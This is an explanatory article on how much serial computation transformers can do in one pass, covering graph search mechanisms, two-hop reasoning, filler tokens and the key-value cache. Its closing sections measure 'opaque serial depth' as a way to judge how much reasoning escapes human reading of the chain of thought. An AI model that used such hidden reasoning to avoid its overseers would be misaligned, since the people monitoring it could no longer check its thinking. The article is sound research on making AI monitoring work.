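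*Sokoban is PSPACE-complete* (1997), a University of Alberta technical report, proves that the general version of the game is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. The proof turns a computer with a finite memory tape into a Sokoban level that has a solution only if the computer halts and accepts its input. The player's moves carry out the computation, so the solution's length is proportional to the computer's running time. That time can be exponential in the length of the tape, so some levels have solutions too long to write down.

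A recurrent network of reasonable size that runs for a polynomial number of rounds takes polynomial time in total, so it could solve every Sokoban level only if P equals PSPACE, which very few complexity theorists believe. General Sokoban is therefore a poor example of what recurrent networks can do and fixed-depth transformers can't. Graph reachability is a better example. A recurrent network can solve it on graphs of every size with the same weights, by running for more rounds on larger graphs. If the standard conjectures hold, no fixed-depth transformer can solve it on graphs of every size.

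### The ceiling of a task

In ordinary complexity classes, a single wrong answer counts as failure, so proving that a transformer can't solve a problem doesn't rule out that it is right nearly all the time. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) defines a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that any circuit of a given constant depth and polynomial size can reach on it. A transformer without a chain of thought can't exceed this ceiling, however it is trained. Running it or looping a block of its layers a fixed number of times doesn't change this.

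The main example is computing the combined effect of a list of even permutations of five objects. There are 60 such permutations, so a random guess is right one time in 60. If a slightly stronger version of the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than NC1 holds, no shallow circuit does noticeably better than guessing on long random lists.

The proof shows that even a slight advantage over guessing on random lists would be enough to solve every list. A list *g*₁, *g*₂ with product *y* can be disguised by choosing three random permutations *h*₀, *h*₁ and *h*₂, then replacing *g*₁ with *h*₀⁻¹*g*₁*h*₁ and *g*₂ with *h*₁⁻¹*g*₂*h*₂. In the product of the new list, *h*₁ and its inverse cancel, leaving *h*₀⁻¹*yh*₂, from which *y* can be recovered using *h*₀ and *h*₂. The disguised list is completely random, and the same method works for longer lists. A circuit with a small advantage on random lists could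 therefore be run on many disguised copies at once, and the pattern of its answers would reveal *y*. Combining the answers takes only constant depth, so the combined circuit would still be shallow and would solve every list, contradicting the conjecture.

He and colleagues then trained small transformers on this task without a chain of thought, giving them the correct running product at every position during training. Networks with 2, 4 and 8 layers could track the product of up to about 8, 30 and 110 permutations, respectively. Networks trained to write out each running product solved every length tested, up to 128, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased those products.

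The results for language models are harder to interpret. The researchers described the same task in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. Without a chain of thought, no model scored above 3%, even on lists of four. He and colleagues present this as agreement with their theory, but the theory applies only to sufficiently long lists, and a two-layer network trained on the task can handle lists of eight. The language models did equally badly on two easier versions with a ceiling of 100%, so they probably failed because they hadn't learned a way to do the task in one pass, not because they lacked the depth for it. Nobody knows the ceiling on mathematics benchmarks, so we can't use the theory to work out how much of a model's dependence on written reasoning is unavoidable there.

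### When training misses a solution that exists

Training sometimes gets close to what the theory allows. Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers on the same permutation task and measured the longest list each could follow with at least 95% accuracy. That length doubled with every 4.8 additional layers, compared with every 4 in their best theoretical construction. Doubling the width of a six-layer network added only about seven permutations. However, their fitted line gives about 31 permutations for eight layers, under a third of what He and colleagues report for that depth. The two groups trained and scored their networks differently, so the length a network can follow in practice depends on more than its depth. Neither group tested graph reachability in these experiments.

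A shallow circuit can perfectly solve one of the easier versions of the permutation task, but training did not find such a solution. The trained networks scored only 25% on lists of 128 items. They had learned the part of the answer that depends on how often each item appears, which narrows it down to four possibilities, and were guessing among those.

Ye and colleagues found a similar failure on graphs and worked out its cause. They trained ordinary two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 points, and the networks were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind. But when tested on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, the networks got almost none completely right, even though the longest path in these graphs is nine steps, exactly what two layers can handle. Adding layers didn't fix this.

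The networks had learned a shortcut from the training data. Some training graphs contained paths longer than nine steps, which a two-layer network can't trace. The network could still reduce its error on those graphs by guessing that any two points with many links are connected. Mathematical analysis of the simplified transformer showed that training on long paths reinforces this guess, while training on graphs whose paths the network can trace reinforces tracing the links. When Ye and colleagues removed the graphs with overlong paths from the training data, ordinary two-layer transformers learned to handle the separate chains too.

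Training on graphs that were too easy also caused problems. A one-layer network can trace paths of three steps, but one trained only on graphs with paths of up to two steps learned to trace two and failed at three.

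## Do fixed-depth transformers learn to search when trained to?

In theory, a transformer with a few dozen layers can find long paths, but Ye and colleagues had to change their training data before an ordinary two-layer network learned a reliable method. Other researchers have trained small transformers on similar route-finding tasks and then worked out what the networks had learned. In these tasks, the input lists the links between points and names a start and a goal, and the network must give the next step of a route without writing out intermediate steps.

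### Climbing a tree one edge at a time

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) studied a transformer trained on trees, which are graphs that branch out from one point (the root) and never rejoin. Each tree had 16 points, and the goal was always at the tip of a branch. The network had to output the route from the root to the goal, one point per forward pass. At every fork, it had to determine which branch contained the goal before choosing the next point.

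The network had six layers and 1.2 million parameters. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the complete route correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new ones. It works backward from the goal:

1. The first layer copies the name of each edge's upper point onto the token for its lower point, so that one token contains the whole edge. It also copies the goal to the last position in the text, where the network produces its answer.
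2. In the next layer, attention at the last position finds the edge that ends at the goal and copies the point above it.
3. Each further layer does the same for the point that the previous layer found, climbing one more edge.

Six layers can climb five edges, because one layer is used for preparation. Brinkmann and colleagues tested this account by swapping the output of an attention head between trees. If the head in layer 4 passes on only the point three edges above the goal, its output should work equally well in any other tree with the same point in that position. On routes of up to five edges, the swaps barely affected the network's performance.

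The network handles longer routes by climbing from several points in the tree at once. It stores short stretches of route that start from other points in tokens no longer needed for anything else, such as separators. The last position then joins the stretches that overlap. Replacing the contents of these "register tokens" with contents from another tree did not affect performance on routes of up to four edges and barely changed it on five-edge routes, but greatly reduced it on longer ones. The last two layers also contain a fallback that favours next points with branches below them, since a tip other than the goal is a dead end.

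The evidence that this transformer forms a plan in one pass is strong, but most of its method isn't search. Each node in a tree has at most one parent, so climbing from the goal to the root involves no choices. Merging partial paths from register tokens is closer to search, because the network builds several of these paths and uses the ones that fit. The analysis also covers only inputs that list the edges in order from the leaves to the root, although the model was trained on shuffled edges.

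### Merging routes from every point

Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, used directed graphs without cycles, in which several links can lead into the same point, so working backward from the goal also involves choices. In one example, the links are 8→3, 8→4, 3→6, 4→1 and 2→3, and the network has to choose the first step from 8 towards 6. The answer is 3, since 4 leads only to 1, but the network has to look two steps ahead to tell them apart. Saparov and colleagues call this number the lookahead and define it as the length of the route or of the longest wrong branch, whichever is shorter.

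Random graphs rarely need a lookahead of more than one or two, so a network trained on them has little need to learn to search. Saparov and colleagues therefore built a "balanced" training set with equal numbers of examples at every lookahead up to 20. They also removed giveaways, such as the start being the only point without an incoming link when every branch leads out of it. To remove that one, they added a chain leading into the start and extra points with random links.

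They trained six-layer networks on 883 million examples, with up to 41 points per graph. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. "Star" graphs consist only of separate chains that lead out of the start.

| Training graphs | Random graphs | Lookahead 5 | Lookahead 12 | Lookahead 14 | Lookahead 17 | Lookahead 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 99 | 26 | 40 | 51 | 52 | 49 |
| Star | 65 | 100 | 96 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
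| Balanced | 99 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 | 97 |
| Balanced, lookahead up to 12 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 96 | 53 | 49 |

The network trained on random graphs performs almost perfectly until the test requires five steps of lookahead, while the same architecture trained on balanced data gets nearly everything right.

Saparov and colleagues changed individual attention weights to see which changes affected the model's answer. They then altered the input to find which points each important weight depended on, and combined the results into a diagram of the computation for each example. They found that each point's token holds a record of the points that can be reached from it. At each layer, the token takes a point at the edge of its record and adds that point's record to its own. All the tokens do this at once, so the distance covered can double with every layer.

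This method explained between 92% and 99% of examples in the network trained on balanced data, and at most 5% in an untrained network. But the merges don't always lead to the right answer. In the network trained on random graphs, the analysis found a complete chain of merges in 88% of examples with a lookahead of five, yet the network answered only 26% of such examples correctly. Either some other process must be overriding the merges, or the network must be failing to read off the result.

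Merging is closer to search than backward chaining is, because the network builds partial routes from every point, including dead ends, and picks a step that leads to the goal. The selection is crude, as in the Sokoban agent, because training rewards any route that reaches the goal, regardless of length.

### An eight-edge route by both methods

Suppose a route runs from A through B, C, D, E, F, G and H to the goal, I. The table compares chaining back from I with merging when every merge doubles the distance covered.

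| After layer | Furthest point reached by chaining back from I | Furthest point in A's record when merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | I | B |
| 2 | H | C |
| 3 | G | E |
| 4 | F | I |
| 5 | E | |
| 6 | D | |
| 7 | C | |
| 8 | B | |
| 9 | A | |

Merging gets from C to E in layer 3 because C's record has also grown. By the end of layer 2, C's record includes E, and A's token can copy the whole record. By the end of layer 3, E's record includes I, so A's record includes I one layer later. The network must still identify which of A's neighbours lies on the route, a step the table leaves out.

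Pure chaining in a six-layer network gets from I only as far as D, but register tokens could cover the rest. By layer 4, the last position has climbed from I to F. If one register token started at F, it has reached C by then, and another that started at C has reached A. Joining these stretches in layers 5 and 6 completes the route. This works only if register tokens happened to start at suitable points. Full merging avoids this limitation because it keeps a record for every point.

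Six layers of perfect merging would cover 32 edges, well beyond the longest lookahead of 20. But the network trained on lookaheads of up to 12 could handle only 13 and 14 beyond that range, and its accuracy fell to chance on longer ones. Saparov and colleagues found that many of its merges didn't combine the largest records available. Training didn't require better merges, because the network had more layers than its training examples needed. We would expect this weakness without weight tying.

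### Larger graphs and wider networks

Learning became much less reliable as the graphs grew, so the 41-point result doesn't show that the right data solves the problem. Saparov and colleagues trained eight-layer networks on graphs of up to about 50 points, with 14 runs for each maximum size and 236 million examples per run. The share of runs that learned the task fell towards zero as the maximum size increased. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) reads their chart as showing that fewer than 20% of runs succeeded above 40 points.

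Larger networks didn't help. The researchers fixed the maximum at 31 points and compared networks with 0.9 million to 60.4 million parameters. The larger ones were quicker to reach a plateau where their answers were still poor, but they didn't leave it any sooner. The plateau may be an example of Hubinger and colleagues' worry that small improvements don't lead to a search algorithm.

Letting the networks write out steps didn't remove the difficulty either. The researchers trained three-layer networks to continue a depth-first search, which follows one branch to its end, then backs up to try another. Three layers were enough for every graph size they tested, but learning still got harder as the graphs grew.

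### Does standard training fail?

In experiments by Saparov and colleagues, small transformers became less likely to learn the merging method within a fixed training budget as graphs grew, and making the models wider didn't fix this. The researchers infer that future transformers will not solve the search task with standard training, which is a broader claim than their experiments support.

The largest network in the comparison is smaller than GPT-2 small, and the researchers varied width but not depth. The training budget also matters. Their main network, which had two fewer layers but saw nearly four times as many examples, did learn graphs of up to 41 points, close to the size at which most of the later runs failed. It used 1,024 examples per weight update instead of 256, so the two setups made a similar number of updates. Larger batches may have helped, or the main network may have had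 a lucky start. A stronger test would repeat the 50-point runs with larger batches and many more examples. The researchers acknowledge that much larger models might learn to search, and they suggest curricula that move from easy graphs to hard ones.

The number of correct answers given with each training example may also matter. Saparov and colleagues' networks receive one per graph, the next point. Ye and colleagues' networks receive the correct answer for every pair of points, or 400 answers for a graph with 20 points. Their input also gives each point's links directly, so the networks don't have to find them in a shuffled list. Nobody has tested the effects of these differences separately, but the differences make it hard to attribute the failures to the architecture.

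Results on star graphs show how much the training objective can matter. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduced a task on these graphs, in which several chains lead out from a central point and the network must write the path to a goal at the end of one of them. An easy solution is to trace the only path back from the goal and reverse it. Transformers trained in the usual way, to predict each token from the correct tokens before it, still fail. Only the first step, choosing the chain, requires looking ahead. After that, every point has only one outgoing link, so the network can predict the rest of the path by following links.

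*How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) reports that transformers succeed on star graphs when they learn to predict several future tokens at once, because they can't rely on steps already revealed in the training text. Ordinary next-token training also begins to produce planning when this shortcut is removed, but less of it. This fits Saparov and colleagues' table, where a network that had to predict only the first step solved star graphs perfectly. The star-graph failure therefore comes from how the task rewards the network, not from a limit on what a transformer can learn. The shortcut doesn't explain the failures on larger graphs, because the networks in that experiment had no revealed steps to follow.

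Scale helps in some path-finding tasks, but not necessarily by improving search. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (Roy and Saparov, 2025) trained four-layer transformers to predict whether one point in a fixed graph can reach another. The prompt named only the two points, so the networks had to learn the graph from training examples. Larger networks did better when the graph was a grid with one-way links, but did not improve as much when it consisted of separate chains. In the grid, one point can reach another exactly when none of its coordinates is larger than the other's. A network can therefore answer by comparing coordinates, without tracing a path, and accuracy alone would not distinguish this from search.

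### Why long paths reward a shortcut

Unlike in the larger-graph experiments, the network that Ye and colleagues studied fitted its training data almost perfectly, but it used the wrong method, guessing that points with many links were connected. Their analysis shows how this method and the correct one compete inside the same weights.

In their simplified transformer, each point starts with a record of itself and its neighbours. The part of the first layer's score that compares the records of points *i* and *j* has the form

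score = *a* × (entries in both records) + *b* × (entries in *i*'s record) × (entries in *j*'s record)

where *a* and *b* are learned. The *a* term traces links, because it is positive only if the records overlap. The *b* term ignores which points the records contain. In a graph with two separate chains, take one point from the middle of each. Each record has three entries and they share none, so the *a* term is zero, but the *b* term is 9*b*. If *b* is large, the network wrongly connects the chains.

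Training raises both numbers at first, since both help with easy pairs. Overlong paths then strengthen the *b* term, because only that term can reduce the error on them, while pairs of unconnected points weaken it. Ye and colleagues found that the network still solved the separate chains perfectly despite a few overlong graphs in the training data, as long as the tracing part accounted for more than roughly 90% of the sum of the squared weights.

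This explanation doesn't apply to the failures on graphs of 50 points. Eight layers of merging can cover 128 edges, so none of those graphs was too deep for the network. Training only on shorter paths would have removed the examples that required more lookahead, with no obvious benefit.

### Look-ahead that doubles with each layer

Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer can combine depth-first search with a check of what lies ahead. Before each move, the network asks whether any unvisited neighbour can reach the goal within a fixed number of steps. If so, it goes there. Otherwise, it takes any unvisited neighbour, or backs up if there are none. For a transformer with *k* layers, where *k* is at least 3, the horizon is

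1 + 2^(*k* − 3)

The lookahead is two steps with three layers, nine with six, and 129 with ten. The first two layers record direct links, each later layer except the last doubles the distance those records cover, and the last layer chooses the move. The eight-edge route needs six layers. The table above gives nine for chaining and four for perfect merging, but those counts leave out the choice of move.

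This exponential growth was shown for weights that Ma and Sojoudi chose by hand. Their construction needs attention in both directions and an internal vector that grows with the number of points. It also doesn't guarantee shorter searches in the worst case, because it checks only whether the goal is within range and doesn't prioritize the nearest route.

The theorem about learning is much narrower than the title might suggest. It applies to a two-layer network that writes out its depth-first search, with none of the extra look-ahead. Ma and Sojoudi fix the first layer and train only the parts of the second that determine where it attends. The starting weights are small and follow a particular pattern, and the training examples are relabelled copies of one graph. They prove that, under these conditions, the network learns a rule that works on every graph with the same number of points: prefer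 unvisited neighbours, and back up when there are none. In simulations on 16-point graphs, the network eventually chose correctly in all 64,325 test positions.

Even with a suitable architecture and suitable data, the learning result depends on the initial weights. If all the trainable weights start equal, the attention head responsible for backing up never begins to learn under one common convention for the calculation. No comparable proof shows that training finds the deeper look-ahead construction.

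### Maps of mazes

A team led by Michael Ivanitskiy looked for learned search in transformers because of its connection to mesa-optimization. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 to write the shortest route through a maze. The input was a list of connected squares, so the models had to infer the maze's layout from text. The team wanted to know whether a model would explore several routes in parallel, discard dead ends, or rely on rules of thumb. They also hoped to redirect the model by finding and editing its representation of the goal.

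The results they published in 2023 concern a step before search. Saparov and colleagues summarise these results as finding internal representations of the maze map. A model could use such a map to search, but it could equally use it to follow simple rules such as heading roughly towards the goal. Showing search would require evidence that the network represents alternative routes and chooses among them. The project's first mazes also had no loops, so each had only one route and a model could have solved them by closing off dead ends.

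### Comparison with the Sokoban agent

The merging transformers and the Sokoban agent both build many pieces of route at the same time, and each piece grows by combining with information stored elsewhere in the network. In the Sokoban agent, plan-extension kernels copy a plan to the neighbouring square, working from boxes and targets at once. In the transformer, attention copies a whole record from any token whose point lies at the edge of the current record. The operation is local on the graph, but the tokens can be far apart in the text.

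This makes the lack of recurrence less of a limitation. Merging takes far fewer sequential steps than extending a plan one square at a time, so a transformer can make up for having few steps by doing more in parallel, as long as it has somewhere to store the records. It also doesn't need the Sokoban agent's pruning, because it can ignore a record that doesn't contain the goal.

The depth limit still applies. If a transformer's records haven't reached the goal by the last layer, it has to guess or use a rule of thumb. The Sokoban agent can continue from its stored plan on the next move. In practice, though, the agent's plans faded after 10 to 15 squares on very large levels, while Saparov and colleagues' six-layer network handled lookaheads of 20. The comparison favors the transformer, which received a complete list of links and didn't have to push boxes.

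## How many serial steps do language models take in one pass, and does written reasoning remove the limit?

The six-layer network that Saparov and colleagues trained could look 20 steps ahead in a graph. Large language models have many more layers but have managed far fewer steps when they had to answer immediately.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested this on star graphs whose chains all have the same length. The model must name the first point on the chain that ends at the goal, so a model that can't trace a chain from end to end can only guess. Each model they trained learned from chains of a single length, so it couldn't start with shorter ones.

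| Model | How it learned the task | Longest chain |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Training from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuning | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with hidden reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

To pass at a given length, a model only had to do detectably better than guessing for at least one number of chains. Tracing a seven-point chain back from its end also takes only six lookups. On the other hand, GPT-5.4, a model from March 2026, might handle chains of more than seven points with training, but outsiders can't fine-tune it. Fine-tuning worked at least as well as examples for every other language model tested.

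Xu and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is discovering the method when only a complete solution earns credit. The number of layers doesn't seem to have limited the models. Some that trained on five-step chains did better than guessing on chains of up to eight, yet models trained directly on six, seven or eight steps never did. Adding layers to the small transformer didn't raise its limit either, while Saparov and colleagues' mixture of short and long problems took a six-layer network much further. When Xu and colleagues trained models to write out the route backward from the goal, the models learned 20-step chains in 20 weight updates.

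### Two facts in a row

Much of the research on unwritten reasoning uses questions such as "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?" The model has to find John Lennon before it can find Yoko Ono, and researchers call each lookup a hop. But a model may have memorized the answer from its training text, so a correct reply doesn't prove that it made both hops.

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, got around this by training models on 693 pairs of invented facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". For 450 of the pairs, they also trained the models on the combined question (where was Russ's spouse born?), so that the models could learn to combine facts. They then asked the combined question about the other 243 pairs. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o could all recall the single facts and did well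 when they could reason in writing, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer directly.

The same models could combine two facts directly if both appeared in one training document or in the prompt. They could also combine an invented fact with one from their original training. For example, a model taught that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. So these models can make two hops in one pass, but whether they do depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

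One possible reason is that the layers run in a fixed order. If a model stores Hay's birthplace in layer 10 and Russ's marriage to Hay in layer 20, it identifies Hay too late to look up where she was born. Balesni and colleagues point out that this can't be the whole explanation, since facts scattered at random would be in the right order half the time. They also trained Llama 3 to store the first facts in its lower layers and the second facts in higher ones, and it still failed.

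Layer order does matter in some cases. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) describes an experiment in which Biran and colleagues copied a model's activity from a late layer back to an earlier one. This corrected up to 66% of the two-hop answers the model had got wrong. In effect, it added one turn of a loop by hand, which left the model enough layers to finish. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) proposes building the loop into the model. It reports that models generalise when the second hop resembles those seen in training but fail when it doesn't, even if they have learned both facts. We would expect this weakness without weight tying, because training doesn't push a layer to store a fact that the layer never had to use as a second step.

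Correct answers to longer questions are also poor evidence that a model made the hops one by one. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) looked for the earliest layer at which each person or thing in the chain becomes readable, using only questions the model answered correctly. For four-hop questions in Llama 3, the final answer became readable at the last word of the question around layer 4, on average, but the first intermediate step only around layer 19. A model that worked through the hops in order would show the opposite pattern. Perhaps Llama 3 reaches the answer through associations between the words of the question and confirms the steps later, if at all.

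### Do the upper layers take further steps?

If each layer of a model solves part of a problem by building on the previous layer's result, harder problems should make more use of the upper layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for this pattern in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 models. They skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the later layers' output changed.

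In the 80-layer Llama model, skipping a layer in the second half hardly affected what the model computed at later tokens, but it did affect the token the model was about to produce. Csordás and colleagues infer that the upper half mostly adjusts the current prediction and doesn't produce intermediate results for later use. The average depth of the layers that mattered most did not rise with the number of hops in a question or the difficulty of a maths problem. When the researchers matched the layers of a small Qwen model to those of a larger one, the best matches were at the same relative depth, as if the larger model were doing the same work in smaller steps.

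Many of these measurements used only ten grade-school maths problems, and they describe how models use their depth by default. Brauer and colleagues found a more orderly computation in DeepSeek V3 when it had to solve a short chain of equations without writing anything. For example, if *ab* = 51 and *da* = 2*ab* − 21, what is 3*da* − 79? The values needed are 102, 81, 243 and 164, each depending on the one before. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of such problems, and the earlier values became readable in lower layers than the later ones.

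Models sometimes use successive layers for successive steps, but they take far fewer useful steps than they have layers. This weakens the comparison between the Sokoban agent's 63 layers and a frontier model's roughly 100. The frontier model has enough layers for a computation as long as the agent's, but the tests above found chains of only a few steps.

A plan doesn't need many serial steps, though. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested five Qwen-3 models on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should continue with "an" only if it is already going to write "accountant". Only models with at least 14 billion parameters did this consistently. In a poetry task, the models kept track of what they had to rhyme with, but even the large ones did not seem to choose the earlier words to lead up to the rhyme. Choosing "an" to fit "accountant" is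 planning in the sense used for the Sokoban agents, since the model represents a future output and acts on it. But the plan reaches only a few words ahead, and the results don't show that the model compared alternatives.

### How much can a model solve without writing?

We can infer little from the number of hops about how well models answer ordinary hard questions immediately. He and colleagues measured how well they do so by letting reasoning models write a chain of thought, then replacing it with meaningless filler and forcing an immediate answer. They used three versions of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and Qwen3-32B.

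Without a chain of thought, the models solved between 13% and 33% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and the largest did best. Each scored 52 to 60 percentage points lower than it did with the chain. On the harder AIME problems, Qwen3-32B's score fell by 82 points on the 2024 set and 69 on the 2025 set.

He and colleagues describe the accuracy that remains without written reasoning as what a model solves "without any serial computation". That wording is too strong, because a single pass through dozens of layers is already a serial computation. Some of the remaining accuracy may also come from answers the models remember from training. However, these models learned to reason in writing before answering, so a model trained to answer immediately might do better than one whose written reasoning is suddenly removed.

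### Why the cache is not a loop

As a language model writes, each layer stores numbers, called keys and values, that the attention step at later tokens can read. This key-value cache resembles the memory that a DRC agent carries from move to move and can hold far more, but it doesn't let a computation continue from where the last token left off.

Take a transformer with three layers that reads three tokens, A, B and C. A2 stands for what layer 2 computes at token A.

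```
           token 1   token 2   token 3
layer 3      A3        B3        C3
layer 2      A2        B2        C2
layer 1      A1        B1        C1
text         A         B         C
```

Each entry takes input from the row directly below it, in its own column and in the columns to its left. C3 therefore takes input from A2, B2 and C2. One route from the text to C3 goes from A to A1, then to B2, then to C3. Every move to the right also goes up a row, so no route can pass through more than three layers, even with a thousand extra tokens between A and C.

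Suppose A3 contains a useful intermediate result. Neither B1 nor any other entry in the diagram can read it, because layer 3 is the top row. Only a written token can carry the result back to the bottom, at the start of a new column.

In a DRC agent, the top layer's output goes back to the first layer, so a route can run from A3 to B1. The next table counts the layers in the longest route when each network has three layers and the DRC agent has one tick per move.

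| Network | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer reading three given tokens | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recurrent layers, no feedback from top to bottom | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| DRC agent | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Transformer writing three tokens | 3 | 6 | 9 |

The last two rows have the same numbers, but the transformer's route must pass through a written token at each step. In the second row's networks, each layer keeps its own running state, so a route can also move right without going up. Some recent language models combine similar layers with attention. Sheffield and colleagues find that one of these, Kimi-K3, has much more serial depth per layer than a standard transformer, which they consider somewhat concerning for monitoring its reasoning.

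### What meaningless tokens can do

If a model writes dots before it answers, the dots give it extra places to compute but don't let it take more steps in sequence. Early tests suggested that models couldn't use the dots. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a commercial model's reasoning with dots and found no benefit, as Brauer and colleagues recount. Small transformers could learn to use dots, but only with special training on problems that split into parallel parts.

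Larger models have since begun to benefit without such training. Ryan Greenblatt found that 300 counting tokens raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-hop questions from 18% to 34%. Brauer and colleagues then tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. The table shows the percentage of correct answers with either the best or a typical amount of filler.

| Task | Model | No filler | Filler |
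|---|---|---|---|
| Look up one fact and add a number | DeepSeek V3 | 54 | 72 |
| Look up two facts and add them | DeepSeek V3 | 21 | 24 |
| | Kimi K2 | 27 | 36 |
| Find a letter in the name of a looked-up place or thing | DeepSeek V3 | 61 | 70 |
| | Kimi K2 | 69 | 75 |
| Solve a chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31 | 61 |
| | Kimi K2 | 18 | 36 |

Brauer and colleagues could read much of the computation from the models' activity at the filler tokens. When DeepSeek V3 had to recall two numbers and add them, the first number was clearest at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered incorrectly, both numbers were present but the sum was missing. To test whether the model used this information, they copied the cache at the filler positions from one problem into another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the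 first problem's answer 13% of the time when it had to look up one fact, and 6% of the time on the equations. More often, the swap made that answer more likely, but the model still didn't choose it.

Filler helped most on the equations, which is a little surprising because each step there depends on the one before. The intermediate values appeared in the same order through the layers as without filler, but were spread over more positions. This fits the cache argument, since the model took no more steps than its layers allow. It also suggests that models often fail well before they reach that limit, and that extra positions help them use the depth they have.

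A change in accuracy when filler is added doesn't by itself show that a model computed anything at the filler tokens. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B with four-digit multiplication. The gains varied greatly with the kind of filler and never matched those from real written reasoning. A second model, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 90.6% on multiplication after ten examples. Fibonacci numbers as filler improved this by 1.5%, but lists of animals or colours cut it to nearly zero. The animals presumably changed how the model interpreted the task.

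### Measuring opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of operations that a system can perform between points where a person could read its intermediate results. Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated upper bounds for Google's Gemma 3 models, treating every token as readable. The bound is 4,490 operations for the smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, and 11,662 for the largest, with 27 billion. For the largest, the formula is

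11,322 + 20 log₂ *T*

where *T* is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text adds just 20 operations.

Sheffield and colleagues use slightly different rules for what counts as one operation and give an approximate formula for any standard transformer:

depth ≈ *L* × (4 log₂ *d* + log₂ *S* + 17)

Here *L* is the number of layers, *d* is the number of values in the model's internal vectors, *S* is the number of tokens, and each logarithm is rounded up. A model with 80 layers and vectors of 8,192 values, processing a text of 131,072 tokens, has a depth of about 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Doubling the text would add 80 to the depth, while doubling the layers would add 6,880. Among open models that reason in writing, Sheffield and colleagues found none above 17,000, and this figure has grown slowly in recent years.

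These numbers are upper limits on how many arithmetic operations a model can do in sequence, so we can't convert them into reasoning steps. Adding up a long list of numbers takes over a dozen sequential operations and may contribute almost nothing to a plan. The measure is more useful for comparing designs. If a model fed its final internal state back to the first layer instead of a token, the depth of one pass would be multiplied by the number of times it did so.

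A model's opaque serial depth also depends on what counts as readable by a person. DiffusionGemma produces text by repeatedly revising a whole block, and it passes information between revisions through a bottleneck. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates that its opaque serial depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the bottleneck is unreadable, and 1.1 times if it is readable.

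Sheffield and colleagues settle such cases by how the model learned to use its tokens. A token counts as readable if the model first learned its meaning from ordinary human material and nobody later added new symbols or trained the model to use the token as code for something else. They chose this rule so that a developer can work out the depth before training. The drawback is that a chain of thought still counts as readable even if it turns into gibberish during reinforcement learning.

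### What writing adds, by length

The formal results on chain of thought depend on how the number of written tokens grows with the length of the problem, *n*.

| Tokens written | What a transformer of fixed depth can then do |
|---|---|
| A fixed number | Only problems in TC0, as with a single pass |
| About *n* | Combine a list of *n* permutations, by writing each running product |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Carry out any polynomial-time algorithm, including breadth-first search |

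He and colleagues prove the first row by treating the few passes as one slightly deeper circuit. For the last row, Mirtaheri and colleagues rely on an earlier result by Merrill and Sabharwal. Roughly, each written token records a step of the algorithm, and attention finds the earlier steps that the next one needs. Every pass takes polynomial time, so a chain of this length can solve only problems that polynomial-time algorithms can solve. It presumably still can't solve general Sokoban.

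Mirtaheri and colleagues also worked out how long a chain must be in a simplified case. A graph consists of two separate paths of length *L*, and the model has to say which of two endpoints lies on the same path as the start. If each written token lets the model look up the neighbours of one point, *L* − 1 lookups always suffice, but with (*L* − 2)/2 or fewer, the model does no better than guessing. For a path of 20 steps, 19 lookups are enough, while 9 leave the model at chance accuracy. Real models can make several hops per pass, so they might manage with fewer tokens. When Mirtaheri and colleagues trained small transformers on graph connectivity by reinforcement learning, the chains gradually grew longer.

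A chain may also have to be longer in practice than theory requires. He and colleagues trained four-layer transformers to write only every second running product in the permutation task, or every fourth, and so on. None of these models did better than chance. The theory doesn't predict this failure, although He and colleagues present it as support, because a chain half as long as the problem still grows with the problem's length. Four-layer networks can follow about 30 permutations in one pass with the right training, so this looks more like another case of training failing to find a solution that exists.

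Written reasoning removes the fixed limit on serial depth if the model writes enough and has learned what to write. Even with its full chain of thought, which in principle gave it unlimited depth, Qwen3-32B combined four permutations correctly 62% of the time and eight only 29% of the time.

### Written reasoning and thinking steps

A DRC agent runs through its layers again at each thinking step, and a language model does the same for each token it writes. But the two systems carry very different amounts of information from one pass to the next.

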